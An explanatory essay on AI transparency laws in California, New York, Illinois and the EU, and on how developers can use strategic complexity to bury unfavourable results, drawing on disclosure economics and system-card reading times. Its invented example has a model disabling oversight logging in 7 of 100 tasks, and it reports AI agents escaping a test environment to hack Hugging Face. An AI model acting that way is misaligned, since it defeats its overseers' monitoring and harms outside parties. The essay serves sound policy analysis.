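# How strategic complexity in disclosures could defeat AI transparency mandates

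## What AI disclosure rules require and what they leave to the developer

AI disclosure mandates are laws that require AI developers to publish specified information about their models or give it to a regulator. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all adopted such laws since 2024. The information includes the data a developer used for training, the tests it ran for dangerous abilities and the precautions it has promised to take. Disclosure mandates are much older than AI (lenders must state the cost of a loan, and food makers must state what a packet contains). They assume that people who have the facts will choose better, and that companies will behave better because others are watching. This assumption fails if people cannot tell what the disclosed facts mean.

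Suppose a large developer tests a new model on a hundred long computer tasks with the company's safeguards off, and in seven of them the model disables the logging that its supervisors rely on. The company's safety policy requires the model to leave oversight intact in at least 90 per cent of trials. On release day the company posts a 240-page report and states in the summary near the front that results on loss of control stayed within its limits. A table on page 171 contains the entry "oversight consistency, condition C: 0.93". An appendix explains that condition C means safeguards off, but the 90 per cent limit appears only in the policy, on a different web page. Every sentence in the report is true, and the report includes every item the law requires. Yet only a reader who puts these passages together learns that the model switched off its own monitoring in seven of the hundred tasks,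 and nearly everyone else learns only that the results were within the company's limits.

Some of the difficulty in that report is *necessary complexity*, which comes from the subject itself and which no writer could remove without losing information. For example, the report has to explain why anyone would test a model with its safeguards off. But the company could have added a sentence to its summary, without losing any information, saying that the model disabled logging in 7 of 100 tasks with safeguards off and that the company's limit is 10. *Strategic complexity* means making a truthful disclosure harder to understand than its content requires, because the discloser gains when readers misjudge it. This definition depends on motive, which outsiders usually can't see. A rushed team, with one group writing the tables and another the appendix, could produce exactly the same 240 pages. An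 outsider can often show that a document is harder than it needs to be, and can sometimes measure what readers fail to learn from it, but showing that someone intended this result is harder.

Strategic complexity differs from lying, because a liar states something false, and from omission, because an omitted fact appears nowhere in the document, whether or not the law required it. (Vague wording is a borderline case of omission, since a developer that reports "appropriate testing" has told the truth but left out nearly everything.) It also differs from lawful redaction, in which the discloser removes a passage and says so. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, describes such a redaction in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had the right to strike non-public information from the assessment,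 and it struck most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers of the assessment therefore know that material is missing and roughly where, whereas readers of the invented report get more information but no such warning.

### Model cards, system cards and safety frameworks

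Developers were already voluntarily publishing much of what the new laws require. The oldest of the current forms is the *model card*, which describes a model's uses, test results and limits. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed it in 2019 as a short document to accompany a trained model, with results broken down by groups of people and conditions of use. A *system card* is a longer report on a model's capabilities, risks, safety tests and safeguards, which the large laboratories now publish with most major releases. Some companies use "model card" for documents that others would call system cards.

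A *safety framework* is a developer's standing document on how it will assess and limit catastrophic risk. It covers which abilities the developer will test for, what result would count as dangerous, and what the developer will do if it gets such a result. A system card, which describes a particular model, can be hard to interpret without the framework, because the framework sets the limits the developer used to judge the test results.

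### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the act applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

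A large developer must write, publish and obey a safety framework, which the act calls a frontier AI framework. It has to describe how it "approaches" ten topics:

- drawing on standards and industry best practice;
- setting and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities;
- applying mitigations;
- reviewing those mitigations before release or extensive internal use;
- using outside assessors;
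- updating the framework;
- securing unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- responding to incidents;
- internal governance;
- managing risk from the company's own use of its models.

The legislature defined a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, through listed routes such as weapons assistance, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model's escape from control. It left each developer to set its own thresholds for the test results that should cause concern. A developer must also describe its approach to outside assessment, but the text does not require it to hire an assessor.

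Requiring a company to obey its own framework gives it legal force, but also gives the company a reason to word the framework cautiously. A promise to run "appropriate evaluations" is hard to break, unlike a promise to run a named test every month. The wording of such promises was already in dispute when critics accused OpenAI of breaching its own framework by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model.

The second public document is the *transparency report*, due at or before the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include seven basic facts: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Of these, only the restrictions might concern danger. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the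 extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took under the framework. A developer complies if it publishes all this inside a larger document, "including a system card or model card". The act doesn't define either kind of card or limit the larger document's length, so the required summaries could appear in the 240-page report from the invented case.

The legislature declared in its findings that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, but the act's operative sections don't prescribe a format, common measures or an order of presentation. Developers must publish "clearly and conspicuously" on their websites, which much more naturally refers to how easy a document is to find than to how easy it is to understand. The act requires a "short and plain statement" only in the reports of critical safety incidents that developers send to the state's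 Office of Emergency Services. The public has no right to see those reports, because the act exempts them from California's public records law. The same exemption covers the summaries of risk from internal use that large developers send to the office every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

A developer may redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

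The act's main defence against deceptive disclosure is a ban on any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models or its management of that risk. Large developers also may not mislead about their compliance with their frameworks. "Misleading" covers more than "false", and it might cover the invented report. The state could argue that "within limits" misleads when the limit is on another page and the seven failures are on page 171. The company would reply that the sentence was accurate and point to an exception for statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The act has no test for a true statement that readers are unlikely to find or understand, so the outcome would depend on how a court read two or three general words. Only the Attorney General can bring the case, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation,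 which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that could face it.

### California's AB 2013

An earlier California law, AB 2013, has applied since January 2026. According to the legislative digest on CalMatters, it requires a developer that makes a generative AI system available to Californians to post documentation on its website about the data it used to train the system. The duty covers systems released since the start of 2022 and applies again with each substantial modification. The law has no compute or revenue threshold, so it reaches far more companies than SB 53 does.

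The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets covering twelve topics. Six call for description: the sources or owners of the datasets, how the data serve the system's purpose, the number of data points (the act accepts general ranges), their types, when the developer collected them, and when it first used them. The other six concern whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain personal information, whether they contain aggregate consumer information, whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and whether it used synthetic data. A company can answer most of these six with one word.

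The act does not define how much detail "high-level" requires. It also has no trade-secret exemption like the one in SB 53, so a developer that regards its data sources as secret cannot lawfully redact them and has a strong reason to describe them too broadly to reveal anything. The drafters may not have intended this incentive to be vague, which would exist even for a company with nothing embarrassing in its data.

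### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it, and signed the revision on 27 March 2026. The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) shows that the revised act closely follows California's, with the same 10^26 threshold, the same $500 million revenue threshold, a framework on the same topics, a transparency report with the same contents and a similar ban on misleading statements. The revision also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier levels, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

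Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53. New York's Department of Financial Services may also write whatever rules it needs to carry out the state's act, a broad power that, as DWT notes, the California agency in charge lacks. This second difference bears more directly on complexity, because if frameworks turn out to be unreadable, New York's regulator could try to prescribe something better, while California would probably need new legislation.

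Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that goes beyond the other two by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later (DWT, 2026, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*). A federal law could still override all three state laws, as a September draft proposed (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

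### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires different disclosures for different audiences. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks, must keep technical documentation ready for the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities. It must also give information to companies that build the model into their own products, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, using a template from the AI Office, but it doesn't have to make the rest public.

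Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts delivered to the Commission in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter requires signatories with a systemic-risk model to give the AI Office a safety framework and a detailed report on the model. They have to publish summarised versions only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information. European officials can therefore expect to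 read far more than the public.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The power to demand more information matters as much here as the fines do, because an official who cannot make sense of page 171 can ask the company what condition C is. The company does not have to answer the same question from a member of the public.

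### What is fixed and what is free

The table sets out, for each mandate, what the law settles and what remains for the developer to decide.

| Mandate | Topics the law fixes | Timing and place the law fixes | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: safety framework | Ten topics, from danger thresholds to internal use | Developer's website; review every year; new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change | Length and order; the thresholds and tests themselves; how firm each promise is; level of detail |
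| SB 53: transparency report | Seven basic facts; for large developers, also summaries of risk assessments, results, outside evaluation and other steps | Developer's website, at or before release | A separate report or part of a system card; length and order; measures; wording; which results to put first |
| AB 2013: training data | Twelve topics | Developer's website, before the system becomes available to Californians, and again after a substantial modification | Length and order; wording; exact counts or ranges; how far to separate one dataset from another |
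| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53, plus an ownership and contact statement for the regulator | Developer's website, at or before release; 72 hours for incident reports | Much the same as SB 53, unless the regulator writes rules |
| EU: public training summary | The headings of the official template, in their order | Public, when the model goes on the market | Wording of the descriptive answers; detail beyond the template's minimum |
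| EU: technical documentation | Lists in the act's annexes | AI Office and national authorities on request; separate information for companies building on the model | Length and wording; many of the measures; layout, for those that do not use the code's form |
| EU code: safety framework and model report | The code's safety commitments | AI Office, normally by the time of release | Many of the tests and risk limits; length and wording; how much to put in a public summary |

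Outside the European templates, the right-hand column contains most of what determines whether a reader understands a document. Legislators had a reason to leave it open. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A law that had fixed the best safety tests of 2024 would already require tests that no longer distinguish between models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. On that account, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be.

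But the argument from rapid change is stronger for some items in the column than for others. Nobody knows which test of biological-weapons knowledge will be right in two years, so it makes sense to leave the choice of test open. That uncertainty doesn't justify letting a developer put a result on one page and the limit needed to interpret it on another.

### Models below the compute threshold

The developer's choices matter only for models that the law covers, and coverage under SB 53 depends on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that many of its models fall below the law's threshold, alongside an article by its chief science officer on ways to pace AI development, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that most of the Claude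 models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, as the Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

Whether those models escape SB 53 depends on which training compute is counted. The statute adds the original training run to any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. A model that took 0.9 × 10^26 operations in its first run and 0.2 × 10^26 in reinforcement learning would therefore exceed the 10^26 threshold, even though neither stage did so alone. A company that quoted only the first figure would make the model look exempt. Anthropic seems not to have done this. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports Anthropic's clarification that the figures include the later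 stages. The statute does not mention the compute a developer uses to run *other* models to produce training data, and it is unclear how Anthropic treats it. Still, most of the 2026 Claude models are probably not "frontier models" under California law.

Anthropic would remain a frontier developer as long as it had trained, or begun to train, at least one model above SB 53's threshold for frontier models. A commenter in backslashN's thread thinks its largest models are probably above it. For its smaller models, SB 53 requires no transparency report. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk does not cover them either, because the act defines that risk by reference to frontier models. Anthropic publishes system cards by choice as well as by law, so readers may notice no difference, but the state could do less about a bad system card for a smaller model.

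A 2026 incident shows how hard it can be to tell which of the law's limits exempts an incident from reporting. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and California officials concluded that this did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). According to IT之家, McCandlish blamed reliance on the compute threshold. But the act's definition of a critical safety incident might have excluded the hack by itself. It mostly requires death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, though it also covers models that deceive their own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurt nobody could therefore fall outside the definition, however large the model was.

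Developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so before December an outsider could not reliably tell whether a given Claude model was subject to the act. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations, which would bring more of its own models under the law. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definition. When it does, it must consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify which models are covered.

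## Why a truthful discloser can gain by being hard to understand

The freedom that disclosure laws leave developers would do little harm if readers punished every unclear document. Around 1980, several economists, including Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, argued that sensible readers would do this. In their argument, known as *unraveling*, sceptical readers take anything unclear as bad news, so every discloser except the worst has a reason to be clear. They were writing about companies that could stay silent, but the reasoning also applies to companies that must disclose and can choose how clearly to do it.

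Suppose a sender knows a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and a reader has to guess it. The reader wants to be accurate, while the sender wants the guess to be as high as possible. The sender can't lie, but can state the number either plainly or in a form so complicated that the reader learns nothing from it.

Suppose every sender starts with the tangled form. The reader's best guess is then the average, 5.5. Senders with 6 or more would do better by stating their numbers plainly, so they switch. Only senders with 1 to 5 still tangle their reports, so the reader guesses 3, and the senders with 4 and 5 switch too. The guess drops to 2, and the sender with a 3 switches. It drops to 1.5, and the sender with a 2 switches. Only the sender with a 1 is left, and tangling no longer hides that number because the reader now guesses 1 for any tangled report.

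The same reasoning applies to the invented company whose model disabled its logging in seven tasks out of a hundred. The company's limit was ten, so a sceptical reader who learns only that the result was "within limits" should assume it was ten. The company would publish the actual figure to avoid that assumption. If unraveling worked, California could let developers choose the format of their system cards, and all but those with the worst results would make their cards readable out of self-interest.

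### What stops the unraveling

*Naivety about hidden information* (Montero and Sheth, 2019) lists the conditions that the unraveling argument requires: readers can verify what the sender discloses, disclosing costs almost nothing, and readers are extremely sceptical about anything left out. The paper notes that readers in earlier experiments were not sceptical enough. But unraveling can also fail when readers are extremely sceptical.

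One reason is that writing plainly can be costly. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) restates the standard result that any cost of disclosing prevents full disclosure. Suppose that writing plainly costs the sender the equivalent of one point of the reader's guess. A sender with a 3 who hides among the 1s and 2s gets a guess of 2. Writing plainly would raise the guess to 3, but subtracting the one-point cost leaves the sender with 2, which is no better. The unraveling therefore stops at 3. For an AI developer, the cost might be staff time in the week before a release, or a lawyer's worry that a plain sentence is easier to sue over than a vague one.

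Unraveling can also fail because readers don't know whether the sender could have written a plain report. This resembles the doubt in the usual models of silence, where readers don't know whether the sender has any information to disclose. Suppose that one sender in five has a subject too difficult for a plain report, whatever the number. A tangled report might then come from a sender with a 9 who couldn't write a plain one. Readers who work out the odds correctly will guess about 3.6 when they see a tangled report, so senders with a 1, 2 or 3 who could write plainly gain by writing a tangled report instead.

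In this case the readers are right on average and nobody has fooled them, but they still overrate the sender with a 1 and underrate the unlucky sender with a 9. Necessary complexity thus makes strategic complexity harder to detect, and AI safety testing involves plenty of necessary complexity.

### The *Complex Disclosure* experiment

*Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) tested the argument in a laboratory game that removed both obstacles by letting every sender be clear at no cost. If readers were also sceptical enough, only senders with the worst number would have any reason to be complex.

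The economists recruited 294 people, none older than 25, for their main sessions at Harvard Business School. Each person played 30 rounds with random, anonymous partners, sometimes as sender and sometimes as reader. A computer showed the sender a secret number from 1 to 10. The sender chose only how many numbers the report would contain, from 1 to 20, and the computer then filled it with whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number. If the secret number was 2, a report of length 1 showed just a 2, while a report of length 20 showed a table of 20 positive and negative numbers that added up to 2.

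The reader had 60 seconds to guess the secret number, without a calculator or scratch paper. A perfect guess earned the reader about 73 cents, while the sender earned more when the guess was higher. After each of the 30 rounds, both players saw the secret number, the report's length and the guess, so they could learn how the other side behaved.

Senders used complexity far more than they would under unraveling. Jin and colleagues counted a report as highly complex if it contained 15 or more numbers. Senders chose such reports 73 per cent of the time when the secret number was 1, 72 per cent when it was 2, 39 per cent when it was 5, and 9 per cent when it was 10. About 15 per cent of senders with a 1 sent a short report even though this was against their own interest, and there was some evidence that such choices came from a sense of fairness.

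Readers guessed too high when the news was bad, averaging 2.2 when the secret number was 1 and 2.9 when it was 2. Part of the excess arose because the computer guessed at random for readers who ran out of time, but without those guesses the averages were still 0.9 and 0.7 too high. Most readers added up correctly, and the median guess was right for every secret number. Mistakes by a minority were still enough to make complexity profitable for senders. Senders with a 2 earned 71 per cent more than they would have if unraveling had worked, measured from the lowest possible payment, and readers earned about 30 per cent less.

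Feedback reduced readers' mistakes but did not eliminate them. Their average error on highly complex reports fell from 1.27 in the first ten rounds to 1.00 in the last ten. Senders also learned, making their reports longer when the number was 1 and much shorter when it was 10. In separate sessions without feedback, readers' errors on complex reports were about the same size.

People seem to see through silence more easily than complexity. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) let senders withhold the number altogether in a companion experiment, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. Many readers trusted silence too much at first, but repeated feedback moved play towards unraveling. A disclosure mandate that replaces silence with complex reports may therefore make readers easier to mislead, because they learn to distrust silence but not complexity.

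Higher stakes might have given readers more reason to concentrate than a few cents a round did, but they don't always prevent mistakes. Jin and colleagues cite a study by Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor of the health plans chosen by 23,894 employees of an American firm. Most picked a plan that was worse than another on the same menu no matter what care they needed, and the mistake cost them the equivalent of 24 per cent of their premiums.

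### Naivety and overconfidence

A *naive reader* is one who doesn't infer bad news from the fact that a disclosure is hard to understand. To find such readers, the economists asked all 294 players, after the last round, to estimate the average secret number behind reports of 16 to 20 numbers. They classed as naive anyone whose estimate was above the true average for that session, and 12.6 per cent of players were. (This test is looser than the definition, since it also catches people who infer some bad news but too little.)

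As a group, the players were too suspicious of the longest reports, estimating that the average number behind them was 2.5 when it was 3.6. Yet when the same players had earlier had a minute to read a long report, they guessed 4.2 on average. They knew that complexity was a bad sign but didn't make enough use of this when they were reading.

Overconfidence is one explanation for the gap. In a test, 160 of the players added up four sets of twenty numbers and then estimated how many sums they had got right. Of these, 33.8 per cent overestimated their scores. Suppose an overconfident reader hurriedly adds up a long report and gets 7. Senders with a 7 seldom send long reports, so there is a good chance that the sum is wrong and the real number is lower, but the reader trusts the sum and guesses 7.

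To compare naivety with overconfidence, Jin and colleagues simulated readers who made addition errors at the rate seen in the test but had correct beliefs about senders. When the secret number was between 4 and 7, these readers guessed 0.18 too low on average, because they rightly allowed for the bad news that complexity implies. The real readers guessed 0.10 too high. When the economists made 12.6 per cent of the simulated readers naive, the average guess was still 0.15 too low, so naivety alone could not explain why people overrated the middle numbers. When they instead added overconfidence at the level seen in the test, the average guess was 0.02 too high, about a fifth of the real readers' error.

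For numbers from 1 to 3, even the unbiased simulated readers guessed 0.71 too high, close to the real readers' 0.77. Nobody can guess below 1, so wrong guesses about a 1 are always too high. A sender at the bottom of the scale therefore gains from ordinary confusion, even when readers are unbiased.

### How many naive readers it takes

A toy calculation shows why naivety does so little for middle numbers. Suppose that a share *n* of readers are naive and guess 5.5 whenever a report is complex. The other readers know that senders with numbers from 1 to *k* are hiding, so they guess the average of those numbers, (*k* + 1)/2. The sender with number *k*, the best of those in hiding, gains by it if the average guess is higher than *k*:

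5.5*n* + (1 − *n*)(*k* + 1)/2 > *k*

No sender can gain if there are no naive readers (*n* = 0). Otherwise, each sender can gain only if the share of naive readers satisfies *n* > (*k* − 1)/(10 − *k*).

| Sender's number (*k*) | Hiding pays if the share of naive readers is |
|---|---|
| 1 | anything above zero |
| 2 | above 12.5% |
| 3 | above 28.6% |
| 4 | above 50% |
| 5 | above 80% |
| 6 or more | (hiding never pays) |

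When 12.6 per cent of readers are naive, as in the experiment, only senders with a 1 or a 2 gain by hiding their number, and the sender with a 2 barely gains, since the average guess is 2.004. If half of all readers are naive, senders with numbers up to 3 gain, and the sender with a 4 neither gains nor loses.

The calculation assumes that the sender's payoff rises linearly with the average guess. In the experiment, raising the guess from 1 to 2 earned the sender 25 units, but raising it from 9 to 10 earned only 8. A few very high guesses therefore counted for less, and with those payments a sender with a 2 would lose slightly by hiding from this mixture of readers. The calculation also assumes that readers learn nothing from a complex report itself, but most readers in the experiment got the sum right.

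Even so, it agrees with the simulation that no sender with a 4 or a 5 should gain by hiding when 12.6 per cent of readers are naive. Yet in the experiment senders with those numbers often hid them, and readers who met the deadline overestimated the hidden numbers by between a fifth and a quarter of a point. Something other than naivety caused this. That affects the choice of remedy, because a campaign to warn people that companies bury bad news would tell most of these players only what they already believed.

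### Why competitors may not expose it

If complexity misleads customers, a competitor that points this out may still fail to win them over. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) shows why. The paper studies product features that a firm hides although it could reveal them almost for free, such as the cost of ink for a printer.

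In their main example, a hotel room costs Hilton $100 to supply. Hilton advertises it for $80 and makes up the difference from guests who spend $20 on extras such as parking and telephone calls, which they hadn't thought about when booking. A rival chain called Transparent charges $100 with the extras included, and warns Hilton's guests about what they are paying. Once warned, the guests go back to Hilton, because they can take the $80 room and avoid the extras by bringing a mobile phone or taking a taxi. Doing so is about $10 worth of trouble, which still leaves them $10 better off than at Transparent, so Transparent gains nothing by educating them.

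More generally, Gabaix and Laibson find that hiding survives competition if the share of buyers who overlook the extras exceeds the cost of avoiding them divided by the highest price a firm can charge for them. With the hotel's figures, that share must be more than half.

The argument depends on informed guests getting a cheap room at the expense of uninformed ones. Careful readers of a safety report get no similar benefit, so the model doesn't carry over directly to AI. But a rival developer could have another reason not to teach people how to find a table of unfavorable results in a competitor's system card, since they could use the same skill on the rival's own card.

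Ellison and Wolitzky (2012), in *A search cost model of obfuscation*, reach a similarly gloomy result without assuming that buyers make mistakes or misunderstand how firms behave. Some buyers in the model learn every price without effort. The others must spend time finding each firm's price, and each extra minute bothers them more than the last. A firm can lengthen the search, for instance by scattering its fees over several pages, and buyers discover this only when they visit the firm.

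Suppose the highest price in a market is the most a buyer will pay before trying another shop. A firm could charge slightly more if it also wasted slightly more of the buyer's time. The buyer, now more tired, would find another search less appealing and pay the higher price. Every firm can do this, so the top price rises to what a monopolist would charge. If better technology makes searching quicker, firms add delay to make up for it. Even buyers who can compare prices effortlessly are worse off, because prices are higher throughout the market.

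A business customer comparing AI developers could be in a similar position. After spending two days on one company's system card, the customer would be less inclined to read a second 240-page report than they would have been at the start.

### Hiding under a mandate

In Ellison and Wolitzky's model, a monopolist has no reason to waste consumers' time. Persson (2017), in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, found that a monopolist may have a reason if a law forces it to disclose something unwelcome. Suppose consumers have limited attention and can examine only two topics closely, and the law makes the firm mention the one topic that might put them off. If the firm mentions it alongside 99 harmless topics, a consumer who picks two at random has a 2 per cent chance of finding it. As the cost of adding topics falls towards zero, the firm adds more, and consumers end up as ignorant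 as they were before the law.

This result depends on what consumers would do if they learned nothing. If they would buy anyway, learning more can only lose the firm a sale. If they wouldn't buy without knowing more, the firm wants them to understand. Disclosure laws for AI mostly create the first situation. California's SB 53 lets a developer release a model without anyone's approval, so if an official can't understand the report, the official does nothing and the model stays on the market. A law that kept the model off the market until the official was satisfied would give the developer a reason to make the report clear, at least to the official.

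Persson shows that even requiring a short, easy format can fail to prevent information overload, because the firm can make the product itself more complicated without changing its total value. A landlord who has to state the rent plainly can split it into separate charges for maintenance, parking, laundry and moving in. Each charge is easy to understand but too small to change a tenant's mind. An AI developer might similarly replace one limit on dangerous behaviour with thirty, for different versions of the model, groups of users and sets of safeguards. Even if a clear table listed all thirty, most readers would still not know whether the model was safe enough.

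Persson's extreme results hold only if adding topics and components costs the firm almost nothing. Extra pages in a system card cost little, but thirty real limits, each with its own tests, would cost more, and a specialist would probably notice the change.

### The readers of AI disclosures

Unlike the players in the experiment, people who read AI disclosures have more than a minute and can use software, and some can ask the developer questions. But nobody tells them afterwards what the true number was, and they may not know the scale, whereas every player knew that the secret numbers ran from 1 to 10.

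Regulators come closest to being the sceptical readers that unraveling requires. They know that the developer has an interest in their conclusions, they can hire specialists, and the EU's AI Office can demand missing information. But they might misjudge how far a developer's evidence supports its claim that a risk is low. Difficult reports could also lead them to lower their standards. Jin and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which this happens, where even good disclosers add complexity so that a certifier will ask for less.

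Business customers can test a model themselves and stop paying if it disappoints them. They soon learn whether it writes good code, but they may never learn whether it would help someone build a weapon. They might also assume that results from tests with the developer's safeguards switched on apply to a version they have altered. Because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people, customers have little reason to spend a week reading the chapters about risk.

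A journalist writing on release day may have only a few hours with the report and may rely on its summary. The article will then repeat "within limits" and omit what is on page 171. Most of the public will never open the report, so its difficulty affects them mainly through journalists and others who read it.

All these readers face many results at once. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment in which senders had several attributes to disclose. Senders expected readers to become more suspicious of whatever was left out, especially if only one attribute was disclosed, but readers did not. If people treat confusing results the same way as missing ones, a clear page about cyberattacks will not make them warier of a confusing page about loss of control.

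When some readers are experts who can decode what lay readers can't, complexity is no longer a reliable sign of bad news. In *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, Aghamolla and Smith (2022) sorted American companies' quarterly results from 1994 to 2019 by how the share price reacted. The reports were most complex when the news was either very good or very bad. The differences were small (a standard index of reading difficulty stayed close to 19.6 in every group), and share prices are only an indirect guide to what managers knew. Aghamolla and Smith propose that managers with very good news add technical detail to convince the experts, while managers with very bad news add padding, and lay investors can't tell the two apart.

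Lay readers of system cards have the same problem. A developer that tested thoroughly will have more to explain than one that ran a few tests, so a reader who distrusted all long reports would penalise the more careful developer.

Experts can be overconfident too. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research in which people overrated themselves more as tasks became harder. They leave open whether their own finding, which concerns long sums, also applies to difficult or vague language. A system card contains long sums as well as both kinds of language.

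Reputation could also restrain developers, but only if somebody finds the results they bury. The experiment's players met as strangers, whereas a few large laboratories publish a system card with almost every major release, and readers can remember which of them buried a bad result. Gabaix and Laibson expect buyers to learn about any particular hidden fee in time, but they expect hiding to continue because new buyers arrive, old ones forget and firms invent new ways to hide. A hidden fee at least appears on a bill, while a developer that has understated the risk of a catastrophe may go years without any event that exposes the mistake, so readers get few chances to learn whose reports to distrust.

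## Length and scattered documents

A company can make a true statement hard to find by surrounding it with other true statements. Many readers stop early, so fewer people see a result on page 171 than one on page 3. Those who reach it may still need a definition from an appendix or a limit published in another document to understand it. The invented report about the disabled logging combined all these obstacles. Real system cards are long enough to create the same obstacles, whether or not anyone intends it.

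### How long a system card takes to read

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models has 319 pages, by the count that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) gave on his blog the next day. Its text comes to about 580,000 characters. If a word and the space after it take up six and a half characters on average, that is about 89,500 words, or 280 a page. At 250 words a minute, which McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, give as typical for people with a high-school education, the whole card takes

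89,500 ÷ 250 = 358 minutes,

or about six hours. This is probably too low, since readers have to stop at tables and work out what each test measured. At the same speed, someone who started the invented 240-page report at the beginning would reach page 171 after a little over three hours.

Few people would read a card that way. The summary of the Fable 5 card, on pages 3 and 4, takes about three minutes to read. A reader who cares only about catastrophic risk could use the contents list to find the chapters on Anthropic's risk thresholds, cyberattacks and alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend). Together these chapters fill 173 pages and still take more than three hours to read.

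Other companies' cards are much shorter. An online thread from July 2026 counted 77 pages for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and 26 for Google's Gemini 3, which at 280 words a page would take about 86 and 29 minutes to read. Page counts are a rough guide, because one company may put into its card what another publishes separately. Still, a customer comparing all three cards would need nearly eight hours, and would soon have to start again because Anthropic replaced Fable 5 in September with Fable 5.1, whose card has more than 200 pages, and released Fable 5.2 as the next replacement in November.

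### What people do with privacy policies

Privacy policies show how people treat long disclosures, because companies have posted them for decades and nearly everyone online has agreed to some. In 2008 McDonald and Cranor estimated how long an American would need to read, once a year, the policy of every website he or she visited. A typical policy among 75 popular sites had 2,514 words, or ten minutes' reading. From audience figures for a single month, they estimated that the average user visited 1,462 different sites a year. Multiplying the two gives 244 hours, or 40 minutes a day, with a range from 181 to 304 hours. (The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, which doesn't match its own table.)

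The number of sites is the weakest part of this estimate. McDonald and Cranor multiplied the monthly count by 12 and subtracted about 29 per cent for repeat visits, based on how much people's visits overlapped from week to week. The overlap is probably greater over a whole year. But even a third of the estimated time would be 81 hours, which hardly anyone would spend reading privacy policies.

McDonald and Cranor also timed people who were looking for particular facts. They gave each of 212 participants one of six policies and asked five multiple-choice questions, such as whether the company could put them on an email marketing list. The longest policy was almost seven times as long as the shortest, yet the median times ranged only from 18 to 26 minutes. Length therefore adds less time for people searching for an answer than for people reading every word. But searching was slow even in policies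 of ordinary length, about 2,500 words. Answering the questions took 23 or 24 minutes, more than twice the estimated time for reading the whole policy. Cutting a system card in half might save a searcher much less than half the time.

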